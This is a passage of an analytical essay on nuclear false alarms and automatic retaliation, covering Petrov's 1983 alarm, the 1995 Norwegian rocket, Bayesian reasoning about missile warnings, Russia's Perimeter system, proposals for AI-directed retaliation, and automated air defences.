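Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, called the alarm "the closest our country has come to accidental nuclear war". He thought relations had become so bad that the whole Soviet system, not only its leaders, expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. He believed that leaders who heard that missiles were coming, and had only a couple of minutes to decide, would have chosen to fire. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counter-intelligence at the KGB, said that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, deeply distrusted Americans. Kalugin feared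 that the leadership might have decided to attack first because it thought an American attack was coming.

Podvig doubts that a satellite alarm alone would have led to a strike. He accepts that such an alarm could have set off the chain of decisions that made retaliation possible, but the chain was long. In his 2025 paper he describes it roughly as follows:

1. The command centre of the early-warning army, and perhaps that of the Air Defence Forces, evaluated the alarm. An alarm for a massive launch may have gone up automatically, with the evaluation to follow.
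2. The duty officer at the General Staff contacted the national leadership. The conference call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a *preliminary command*. In peacetime the Soviet missile forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and this command made it possible to transmit one.
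4. The General Staff waited for positive confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide against it.

If Soviet leaders followed the procedure, a reflection from a cloud would have got no further than the third step, because no warheads would have exploded. The preliminary command would still have been serious, because it would have prepared the Soviet arsenal for use at a time of great tension. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high because it was not a launch order.

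The procedure reflected a decision from the late 1960s, when a high-level Soviet commission examined launch on warning and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack and then retaliating. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos. Geography also made launch on warning unattractive. The Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its borders, so waiting for radar to confirm a satellite report would have used up most of the time available for a decision.

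Soviet planners were also ready to accept heavy losses. One document assumed that only about 15 per cent of the mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who expected such losses had less reason to fire quickly for fear of losing their missiles. In the early 1980s the military began to prepare for launching while an attack was still under way, but Podvig maintains that this too depended on detecting explosions first. He adds that Soviet leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, as an accident and not retaliated.

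Russia's mission to the United Nations took a similar position in 2006, when an American peace group honoured Petrov in New York. It said that neither country could consider using nuclear weapons based on data from a single source, and that one person could not have started or prevented a nuclear war. The statement deserves less weight than Podvig's analysis because the Russian government had an interest in presenting its nuclear forces as safe.

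Podvig's case has weak points. He concedes that the Soviet system technically allowed the leaders to launch on the warning system's data alone, although he thinks they would have found it extremely risky. Much of his evidence comes from interviews and the writings of former Soviet specialists. His emphasis also shifted. *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (Podvig, 1994) described warning satellites as vital to a launch-on-warning capability that was an important part of both countries' deterrence. By 2003 he was arguing that the Soviet Union had never treated launch on warning as its main option.

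On balance his account is more persuasive, at least for an alarm of five missiles. It explains how the decision would have moved from one level to the next, and at several of those levels somebody could have stopped it. Blair's argument rests more on the fear and haste of the moment. It cannot be dismissed, because no one knows whether frightened leaders would have waited for the explosions, as the procedure required. The evidence does not establish the common claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. It is safer to say that he stopped a false warning at the lowest level, before it reached people who would have had less time and less technical knowledge to judge it.

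### How the Soviet military treated Petrov

Votintsev praised Petrov at first and, by Petrov's account, promised him a reward. Votintsev later said that the military had duly noted Petrov's "correct actions". Investigators questioned Petrov intensely, and he believed that they wanted to make him the scapegoat and blame human error rather than admit that the system had gone into service too early and with faults. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to record the events in the war diary.

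He never received the reward. He thought honouring him would have obliged the military to punish the influential scientists and senior officers responsible for the system. He said nobody had punished him for his decision. The military moved him to a less sensitive post, and he left the service in 1984. He denied the claim in some Western accounts that his superiors had forced him out. He suffered a nervous breakdown, and later worked at the research institute that had developed the warning system, until he retired to care for his wife, who had cancer.

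The outside world learned of the alarm only in the 1990s, through Votintsev. Petrov later received several awards, including the Dresden Peace Prize in 2013, and was the subject of the film *The Man Who Saved the World*. He died in May 2017, aged 77, and most newspapers did not report his death until September.

Petrov said he did not know whether to consider himself a hero. "I was simply doing my job," he told the makers of the film. His wife knew nothing about that night for ten years, and when she asked him what he had done, he told her he had done nothing.

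## Why a missile warning needs human judgement, and how strong that argument is

Petrov thought a false alarm more likely than an attack before he had any proof. A general argument supports him:

1. Nuclear attacks are extremely rare. No warning system has ever had to report a real one.
2. False alarms are much more common.
3. Most alarms are therefore false, even if the sensor is good.
4. Nobody can call back a missile launched in response to one.
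5. Something other than the sensor must therefore judge an alarm before anyone acts on it.

The conclusion requires a separate check, but it does not yet require a person.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

The *base rate* of an event is how often it occurs overall, leaving aside the evidence in a particular case. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with that evidence. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate of nuclear attack.

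Suppose a country can expect one attack a century, and its sensor detects every attack but also gives two serious false alarms a year. Over a century it would get 200 false alarms and one real one, so each alarm would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. Even if a much better sensor cut false alarms to one every ten years, the chance would be only about 9 per cent.

Further evidence changes the odds in a simple way:

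*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is in a real attack than in a false alarm. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. Petrov's empty radar screens had a ratio close to 1 because they would have been empty either way.

| Situation | Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Odds of a real attack | Probability |
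|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm in peacetime | – | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| The same, and an independent sensor agrees | 1,000 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| One alarm in peacetime, showing only five missiles | 1/100 | 1 to 20,000 | 0.005% |
| One alarm in a crisis, with an expected rate of one attack a year | – | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The same, and an independent sensor agrees | 1,000 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |

The second row is the case for dual phenomenology, and the third is Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm. In a crisis the sensor works as it did before, but a report that officers could have dismissed in peacetime has a one in three chance of being real. That figure depends on how likely people think an attack is, which is a political judgement. Chatham House argued that the distrust of 1983 left perhaps the slimmest margin for misinterpretation.

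The probability of attack needed to justify a launch depends on how bad each mistake would be. If firing at a false alarm is 100 times worse than waiting through a real attack, a leader should wait unless the probability exceeds about 99 per cent. Two agreeing sensors in peacetime give only 83 per cent, and launching at that level would start a nuclear war by mistake one time in six. In the crisis example, two agreeing sensors put the probability above the threshold, so the base rate alone does not rule out launching on a warning.

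### What breaks the calculation

The factor of 1,000 assumes that the sensors fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, one fault disables or corrupts several parts that are meant to back each other up. Suppose that one false alarm in a hundred comes from a fault that makes both sensors appear to report an attack. The likelihood ratio then drops from 1,000 to about 91, and the probability of a real attack from 83 per cent to 31 per cent. More sensors that share the fault could not raise the probability above 33 per cent.

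Such a fault occurred in the Soviet Union on 13 January 1978. According to Podvig, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East was showing his system to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

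In November 1979, data from a realistic training tape entered the American early-warning stream and caused a similar false alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because such a tape contains everything that the sensors would show in one. Only someone or something that looked beyond those data, he argues, could have recognised the error. But the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing. Lin's conclusion therefore holds for a system that received its data after the tape's data had entered the stream. A system with separate lines to the sensors could have detected the contradiction.

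Rules for a crisis can also stop warning signals from being independent. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Any two of these were enough for a high-confidence warning. In the example above, a crisis multiplies the odds by 100 and a second sensor multiplies them by 1,000, so a rule that treated the two as equal would give a high-confidence warning when the probability of an attack was 33 per cent. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack. In a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained outage as a sign of attack, so one broken sensor could have confirmed a false report from another.

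Another difficulty is that nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Engineers can count false alarms and learn from test launches what a missile looks like. But to train a learning system to recognise an attack, they would have to use simulations, and the attack that appeared on the screens in November 1979 was a simulation. The base rate of attacks is also uncertain. If it were one in a thousand years rather than one in a hundred, the probability of a real attack when two sensors agree in peacetime would be 33 per cent, not 83.

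The calculation also requires an estimate of how often a given reading occurs when there is no attack, and no such estimate exists for something new. The designers of the Thule radar, for example, had in effect put the chance of a false alarm from the moon at zero. Lin argues that AI is no better equipped than people to deal with possibilities nobody has thought of, and that people can sometimes guess at them.

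### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's north-west coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar detected it, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. The case is a useful test because the radar correctly detected a large rocket climbing above the horizon, but the rocket still had to be identified.

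David Hoffman reconstructed the alarm in a *Washington Post* article, which Roberts (1998) entered into the Congressional Record in a Senate speech, *NATO Expansion*. Norway's foreign ministry had sent Russia a routine notice in December, but it never reached the radar crews. The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, larger than any of the 607 research rockets Norway had launched since 1962. The commander of the Russian radar forces said afterwards that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight.

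The radar operators risked a reprimand for a false alert. But a real missile could have hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes, so they reported an unidentified missile. The general on duty also passed the alert on rather than risk blame for a disaster. In Hoffman's account, the alert then activated the briefcases of Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who followed the rocket on their terminals as they talked. A Russian president who wanted to fire before enemy missiles landed had about eight minutes to decide.

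The single rocket on the screen might not have reassured Russian officers, even though the Cold War was over and Petrov's reasoning would have made this an easy case. Western officials later suggested that the officers might have feared a lone missile meant to explode at high altitude, where its electromagnetic pulse could disable the command system before a larger attack.

Russia also lacked a second sensor that could settle the question. One group of its satellites watched only the American land-based missile fields, and two others covered the oceans incompletely. Russia settled it by tracking the rocket for longer. An officer at the warning station later told the newspaper *Izvestia*, as quoted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and required no extraordinary action.

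Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". The evidence for his claim is thin, and accounts differ on how far the alert went. According to a history page of the US military's European Command, Russia put its nuclear forces on alert. Blair believed the forces received a signal to raise their combat readiness. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that it was "not a full strategic alert", and Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews.

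Podvig doubts that Yeltsin's briefcase was active that day. He found that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system had confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day. Yeltsin had a reason to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's reputation as a military power. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. Podvig has grown more sceptical since his memo for the tenth anniversary, PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, which said that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that it had probably got no further than the early-warning army's command centre, and he rated the danger at three out of ten.

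Yeltsin's statement is direct evidence, but he was an interested witness, and it is unclear whether he saw the alarm while the rocket was in flight. Even if he did, according to Podvig, the most he and his commanders could have done under the standard procedure was send the preliminary command that makes a launch order possible. There is no account of them sending it.

### Estimates of the chance of accidental nuclear war

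Barrett and colleagues used this history to estimate the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because its leaders wrongly believed that an attack was under way. They call this *inadvertent* war, which excludes weapons that go off by accident and launches that no leader ordered.

The three researchers used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The main branch leads to war if a serious false alarm occurs, officers raise it to the level at which the president must decide, and the president decides to fire. Other branches cover false alarms that nobody can resolve in time during a crisis, and nuclear terrorism that resembles a missile attack. The researchers assumed that alarms occur independently and at a constant average rate, which is called a Poisson process. They multiplied the rate of alarms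 by the probability of each further condition to get the rate of war on each branch, then added the branches to get the total.

For the rate of false alarms they used American figures for 1977 to 1983, when there were either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. They put the most likely chance of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 at 2 per cent a year, or one in fifty years. Since most of the inputs were uncertain, they gave each a range of possible values and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. Their preprint gives these results for the annual probability of war:

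| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might believe one only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

These ranges are very wide. If the annual risk stayed constant for fifty years, the first row would imply a total chance of war of between 1 and 97 per cent. The absence of such a war narrows the range very little. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one would cast doubt only on average estimates above about 8 per cent a year. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, had estimated the chance of nuclear war between the two countries at about 1 per cent a year. The similarity between the estimates is weak confirmation, because Hellman's figure covers every route to war and Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of the chance of a crisis from him.

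The weakest input is the probability that a leader would fire in response to a false alarm. No leader has done so, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one who had considered it, Yeltsin in 1995. For events that have never happened, they began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the number of times the event could have occurred but did not. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting Yeltsin as the single case gives one in three. If the alarm never reached him, there are no cases and the formula gives one in two. This part of the estimate would therefore rise if 1995 turned out to be less dangerous than believed, which shows how little evidence lies behind it.

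The researchers also assumed that Soviet and Russian procedures were broadly equivalent to American ones and that both countries could launch before any warhead exploded. Podvig disputes this for the Soviet period, arguing that leaders would normally have waited for explosions. His objection has less force today, because Russian doctrine since 2020 has mentioned using nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data about a missile launch.

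Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and overall trends. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, so that a submarine attack took as long to arrive as one from land, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If each country secretly took its missiles off alert half the time, the median risk would fall to 0.5 per cent.

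The submarine measure works by giving officers more time. In the model, the chance that a false alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If alarms take four minutes on average, about 8 per cent are still unresolved after ten minutes, but only 0.7 per cent after twenty. These figures are again illustrative and apply only to errors that more checking will expose.

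### Whether a machine could reason like Petrov

A computer could do this arithmetic. A programmer could tell it to divide the odds by 100 if an alarm shows only five missiles, and the Soviet system already sorted alarms by size. Software would apply the base rate every time, even at night during a war scare, and without the fear of blame that influenced the Russian officers in 1995. It could also check each launch against a list of announced ones, which would have worked better in 1995 than relying on the bureaucracy, which lost Norway's letter. A system with access to the news could even have reported that Khrushchev was in New York during the Thule alarm.

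A common reply is that designers can program only the reasons they have thought of. This is a good argument against a fixed checklist, but a weaker one against software that can search widely for information. A harder question is where the numbers would come from. The factor of 100 for five missiles rests on a theory of how the enemy would attack. Petrov expected a massive attack, while Russian officers in 1995 may have feared a single missile. A programmer cannot determine from data which theory is right, and an enemy who discovered the software's rule could design an attack to exploit it. However, a human officer has no better data, so this is a reason to distrust confident answers from both officers and software.

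Human judgement is also an unreliable safeguard because it depends on who is on duty. Petrov himself thought that his colleagues would have reported an attack. But a Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s suggests that his scepticism was fairly common. Podvig writes that about thirty command centres of the missile forces received an automatically generated order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake and did not follow it. This is only indirect evidence about Petrov's colleagues, because the order concerned readiness and not a launch. Podvig also notes that Soviet operators generally regarded their warning systems as unreliable, so officers with better equipment might be less suspicious of it.

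That variation also helps protect against common-cause failure. Thirty copies of the same program, given the same false order, would all have obeyed it or all rejected it. People are not fully independent either, since they share training, doctrine and fears, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once.

The most serious objection is that the known false alarms may not be representative. All of them ended without nuclear war, but if one had ended differently, there might be nobody left to study the record. Governments also keep many incidents secret. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, although Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known. The famous cases are also ones in which a person caught a machine's error, while nobody writes about the false signals that software discards. People also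 caused some of the alarms, as the radar commander did in 1978.

People have rejected false missile warnings, often for good reasons, but even a complete list of these cases could not show that they would recognise a real warning. No warning system has ever faced a real nuclear attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have a perfect record, as would a program that labelled every alarm false.

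### Independent checks, time and people

The case for independent checks, and for enough time to use them, holds despite all these objections. Both are needed, whether a person or a program does the checking, because real attacks are rare and missiles cannot be recalled. Warning centres therefore need sensor reports that travel by separate routes, and they should not count a crisis or a broken sensor as a second sighting. Governments can gain time by moving submarines away or by giving up launch on warning.

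The case that the check must be human is weaker. Its best support is that people tend to fail in different ways from the software that raised the alarm, and that they can look for information nobody thought to connect to the system. Both advantages depend on how the decision is set up. Lin describes an automated chain that runs from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation to a national leader. The leader still decides, but has only the information the system provides, and people tend to defer to computers anyway. The leader's agreement would then be almost no further evidence that the attack is real. A separate program with its own data might be a more independent check than an officer looking at the same data as the warning system.

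People have handled decades of real false alarms, and a program that replaced them now would have no such record. A government could build that record by running the program alongside its officers for years without giving it any authority. This would show how well the program rejects false alarms, including some its designers had not foreseen, but not whether it could recognise an attack. Lin considers AI less risky in nuclear systems when people have time to review its output and can compare it with a known truth. A missile warning leaves very little time for review, and people may learn whether it was real only after the missiles land or fail to arrive. But Lin also thinks AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster, giving the people who decide more time.

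## The Soviet Perimeter system and later proposals for automatic retaliation

A government can wait out a doubtful warning more calmly if it is sure it can strike back after a real attack, even with its leaders dead. In the 1970s, Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter, a system meant to give that assurance. It is better known as Dead Hand, a name that suggests a computer able to fire the arsenal by itself, but whether Perimeter ever worked that way is disputed.

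Soviet leaders feared *decapitation*, a strike that would kill them before they could give an order. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of Perimeter, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear took hold in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. The project may be older. *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites a document that dates the project's approval to 1974.

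### From activation to launch

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces, explains how the country could retaliate without a direct order from its leader:

1. During a crisis, the supreme commander gives a central or reserve command post permission in advance to retaliate. This would probably happen at the same time as the preliminary command, which readies the launch system.
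2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on national territory, using seismic shocks and other effects.
3. Other equipment checks whether the command post has lost contact with the supreme commander.
4. If all three conditions hold, the command post can order a launch with its own codes.
5. If the ordinary lines to the missiles are down, the post launches command rockets. These fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes.
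6. Missiles in silos can fire on receiving the signal, without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it too.

Podvig uses the name Perimeter only for the rockets and their command post. The first four steps belong to the wider command system. Some of the disagreement about Dead Hand comes from writers using one name for both.

The Soviet military rehearsed the last two steps on 13 November 1984, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and at first looked like an ordinary test.

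The evidence is strongest for the rockets. General Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that they could carry a retaliation order to launchers that other channels could not reach. The evidence for the sensors, the advance permission and the crew's role is mostly testimony. Podvig writes that "there is almost no information" about Russian command and control. His chapter relies largely on Blair's research, which drew on interviews, and on two 1994 publications by Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet missile forces. The sensors' exact thresholds are unknown, and so is whether anyone has ever switched the system on outside an exercise.

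### Whether a person gives the order

Accounts differ most over the fourth step. Blair described a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow, which the General Staff would activate with a "fail deadly" message containing part of the unlock codes. The bunker's electronics would then detect the explosions and the broken link, compose the launch order and send it to the command rockets. A small team would carry out only some mechanical procedures. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible.

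IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a system that gives the crew a real choice. If the sensors reported an explosion but the line to the General Staff stayed open, the system would wait, probably for between 15 minutes and an hour, and shut down if there were no further signs of attack. If the line went dead, authority to launch would pass to whoever was on duty in the bunker, who could be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. The machine in this account determines who holds authority over lethal force, whereas in Blair's version it holds that authority itself once leaders have switched it on.

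Two Soviet insiders contradicted each other even more directly in interviews collected for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that an automatic system was in place and that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his staff had designed such a trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors, but that it was never built. According to Surikov, his superiors approved the design, but Marshal Akhromeev, evidently while chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

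Both records are summaries from notes, so a misunderstanding is possible. A 1985 memo gives Surikov some support. In it, Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee department for military industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention. Podvig published the memo in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) and wrote that the Soviet Union never built the proposed system.

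Podvig's chapter describes a rejected automatic version of Perimeter that used a countdown. Leaders would activate the system's command post at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch. This would have guaranteed retaliation if the leaders died, while letting them cancel the launch if the warning proved false. According to the chapter, the decision on deployment took account of the danger that nobody could stop the countdown. It is unclear whether this was Surikov's design.

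The evidence suggests that a person would have given the launch order, at least in the 1980s, but it is not conclusive. Belyakov's memo cannot show what was built after 1985, and Podvig accepts in his chapter that a guaranteed launch may have been one of the functions reserved for a heavily protected command centre in the Urals.

### Perimeter's present state

Karakaev said in 2011 that Perimeter was on combat duty. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, threatened the country's potential adversaries by reminding them of the system, but he gave no technical description of it.

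In September 2026 the *Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, reported that Russia had revived Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", in a bunker under Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises their evidence. Procurement records show about 20,000 tonnes of steel and at least 24 underground chambers, with especially heavy work from 2018. A retired major general, V. G. Khalin, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation on trial duty there. A colonel, Y. Andreyev, wrote in 2025 that the site went on combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin said it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

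Podvig told The Insider that the bunker was real but that Russia had not revived Perimeter, because "nothing was ever deactivated". According to Belkin (2026), in *Expert Kazakov*, Alexander Kazakov, a member of a Russian foreign-policy council, also said that Russia had modernised Perimeter but never switched it off. This need not contradict Korobushin's 1992 statement that the system was "not on" and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis, since crews can be on duty around the clock without anyone having given the advance permission.

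Khalin's phrase could describe two very different systems. In one, an officer gives the order and the missiles leave their silos without any action by their crews. In the other, the command post would issue the order by itself, which is automatic in a much more important sense. The construction records show how much Russia has spent on protecting the bunker, but not which kind of system is inside.

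### Could automatic retaliation make leaders less hasty?

The best argument for Perimeter is that it removes a reason to fire early. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack and believes no one could retaliate afterwards has to act on the warning. With Perimeter switched on, the same leader can wait to see whether warheads arrive. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, by the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, gives this as one of the system's apparent purposes.

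In the earlier illustrative calculation, a leader should fire only if the probability of an attack exceeds about 99 per cent. If a system that assures retaliation reduces the harm from waiting to a tenth, the threshold rises to about 99.9 per cent. In the crisis example, two agreeing sensors raised the probability to 99.8 per cent, which would have justified a launch without the system but not with it.

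Waiting for explosions also protects against every false alarm described so far, since none of them involved one.

The argument has a gap because Perimeter protects the order to fire but not the missiles. A command rocket cannot launch a missile that has been destroyed in its silo. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders doubted whether their communications, launchers or missiles would survive an attack, and therefore preferred to strike first. Korobushin said the main aim of the command system was to launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, and that an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Even if Perimeter made Soviet commanders more confident, they kept preparing for a quick launch. Automatic retaliation is more useful to a country whose missiles are mobile or at sea.

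False triggering is less likely than with a warning system, but the safeguards are not fully independent. One nuclear explosion near Moscow, whether an accident or a terrorist attack, could both set off the sensors and cut the link to the leadership. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered that the system was off until a crisis, but did not explain how the sensors would rule out an earthquake. A crisis can also last for years, and Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who took part in the same conversation, recalled that his department had treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period. A RAND report hosted by Russia Matters lists Dead Hand mistakenly indicating an attack as one of its three scenarios for an unintended launch.

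Secrecy weakens Perimeter as a deterrent because it cannot deter an enemy that does not know it exists. Belyakov's memo therefore proposed activating the automatic system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". Secrecy matters much less for calming the country's own leaders, who only need to trust the system themselves, although they could never test it against a real attack.

An enemy that knows about the system will also try to disable it. In a passage quoted in the comments on Podvig's 2006 post, Blair wrote that the radio stations near Moscow had become vulnerable and that the Kosvinsky bunker restored Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate. *Russia Has Modernised the “Perimeter” Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Yesina, 2026) quotes a Norwegian intelligence lecturer who links the recent building work to American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Protecting the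 system from attack makes it harder to stop a mistake. If the system launches when communications go silent, as in the rejected countdown, an enemy gains nothing by cutting the line, but a broken cable could start a war. Requiring a crew to act removes that danger but allows an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the crew.

The United States dealt with the same fear by delegating authority to people. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were nearly the same. Delegation gives more officers the power to start a nuclear war, but each of them can still doubt what the instruments show.

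### The American proposal of 2019

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to decide how to respond. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch.

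They considered three other remedies. The country could build forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place weapons close to its adversaries, which would put them under the same time pressure and give them a reason to negotiate. All three had drawbacks, so the two men added a fourth. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and AI would detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

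Lowther and McGiffin presented their proposed system as more capable than Perimeter because it would assess the incoming threat itself. The best argument for Perimeter is that it waits for explosions, which gives leaders a reason not to launch on warning. That argument does not apply to the proposed system, which would automate launch on warning. It would have to assess warnings like the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 without needing an explosion to confirm them.

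They acknowledged serious problems with AI, including failures they called "numerous". A program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly, but nuclear war offers no such practice. Their main concern, whichever remedy the country chose, was that the time for decisions was shrinking. In the press, Field (2019) summed up their solution more bluntly in *Strangelove redux* as giving AI control over the launch button.

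O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was overstated. He argued that over long distances, Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile and so gives leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, he wrote, but the United States has lived with that danger for decades. His reply answers much of Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article well, but it is weaker against a hypersonic missile fired from close by, which they described as still in development.

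O'Brien's second objection was that a computer would have to rely on bad data. In Go, both players can see where every piece is. Before a war, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and communications lines. In 2019 O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would handle this better than people, though better software could change that. His third objection applies however good the software is. He argued that nobody can hold a computer accountable, so people must make decisions about the deaths of millions.

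He did want AI to help analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear storage site and later in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that made the link sooner could have warned American leaders who were planning an invasion.

Five years later Lowther and McGiffin described their system in more detail. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best matched the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president would switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary, much as Belyakov had proposed in 1985. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each stage, and a person would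 step in if they did not.

Manual mode leaves authority with the president and addresses a real weakness, since, according to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the exercises that rehearse this decision. They suggested that their design as a whole avoids giving AI the power to decide, because the president has chosen every response in advance. But in automatic mode the software would judge whether an attack was happening, which was the question Petrov had to answer. Differently designed algorithms would offer little protection if they all received the same false data.

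O'Brien's alternatives were mobile command posts, more backup communications, sealed instructions for submarine commanders and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. They would help a president survive long enough to give an order, or let a submarine crew act on one written beforehand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. These states may also be least able to afford submarines and spare command posts.

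## Automated air defences and the people who supervise them, 1988 to 2026

For decades, guns on warships and some missile batteries on land have been able to shoot down incoming missiles without anyone pulling a trigger. Militaries have used these weapons in war, and military investigators have reconstructed their worst mistakes in detail. They therefore offer better evidence than nuclear forces do about how well people supervise a machine.

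### Weapons with an automatic mode

Phalanx is a radar-guided, rapid-firing gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for fast objects heading towards the ship, tracks them and fires at them without needing an order for each target. The crew decides when to switch this mode on and can stop the gun with a "hold fire" setting.

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to long-range missiles. The crew enters rules in advance about an object's speed, height, course and other features, and chooses how much the computer may do when an object fits them. At the lowest setting, operators take each step towards a launch. At the highest, called Auto-Special, the computer launches missiles unless someone intervenes. Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence missile system, offers a similar choice. In semi-automatic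 mode, an operator approves each engagement. In automatic mode, the computer engages unless the operator stops it.

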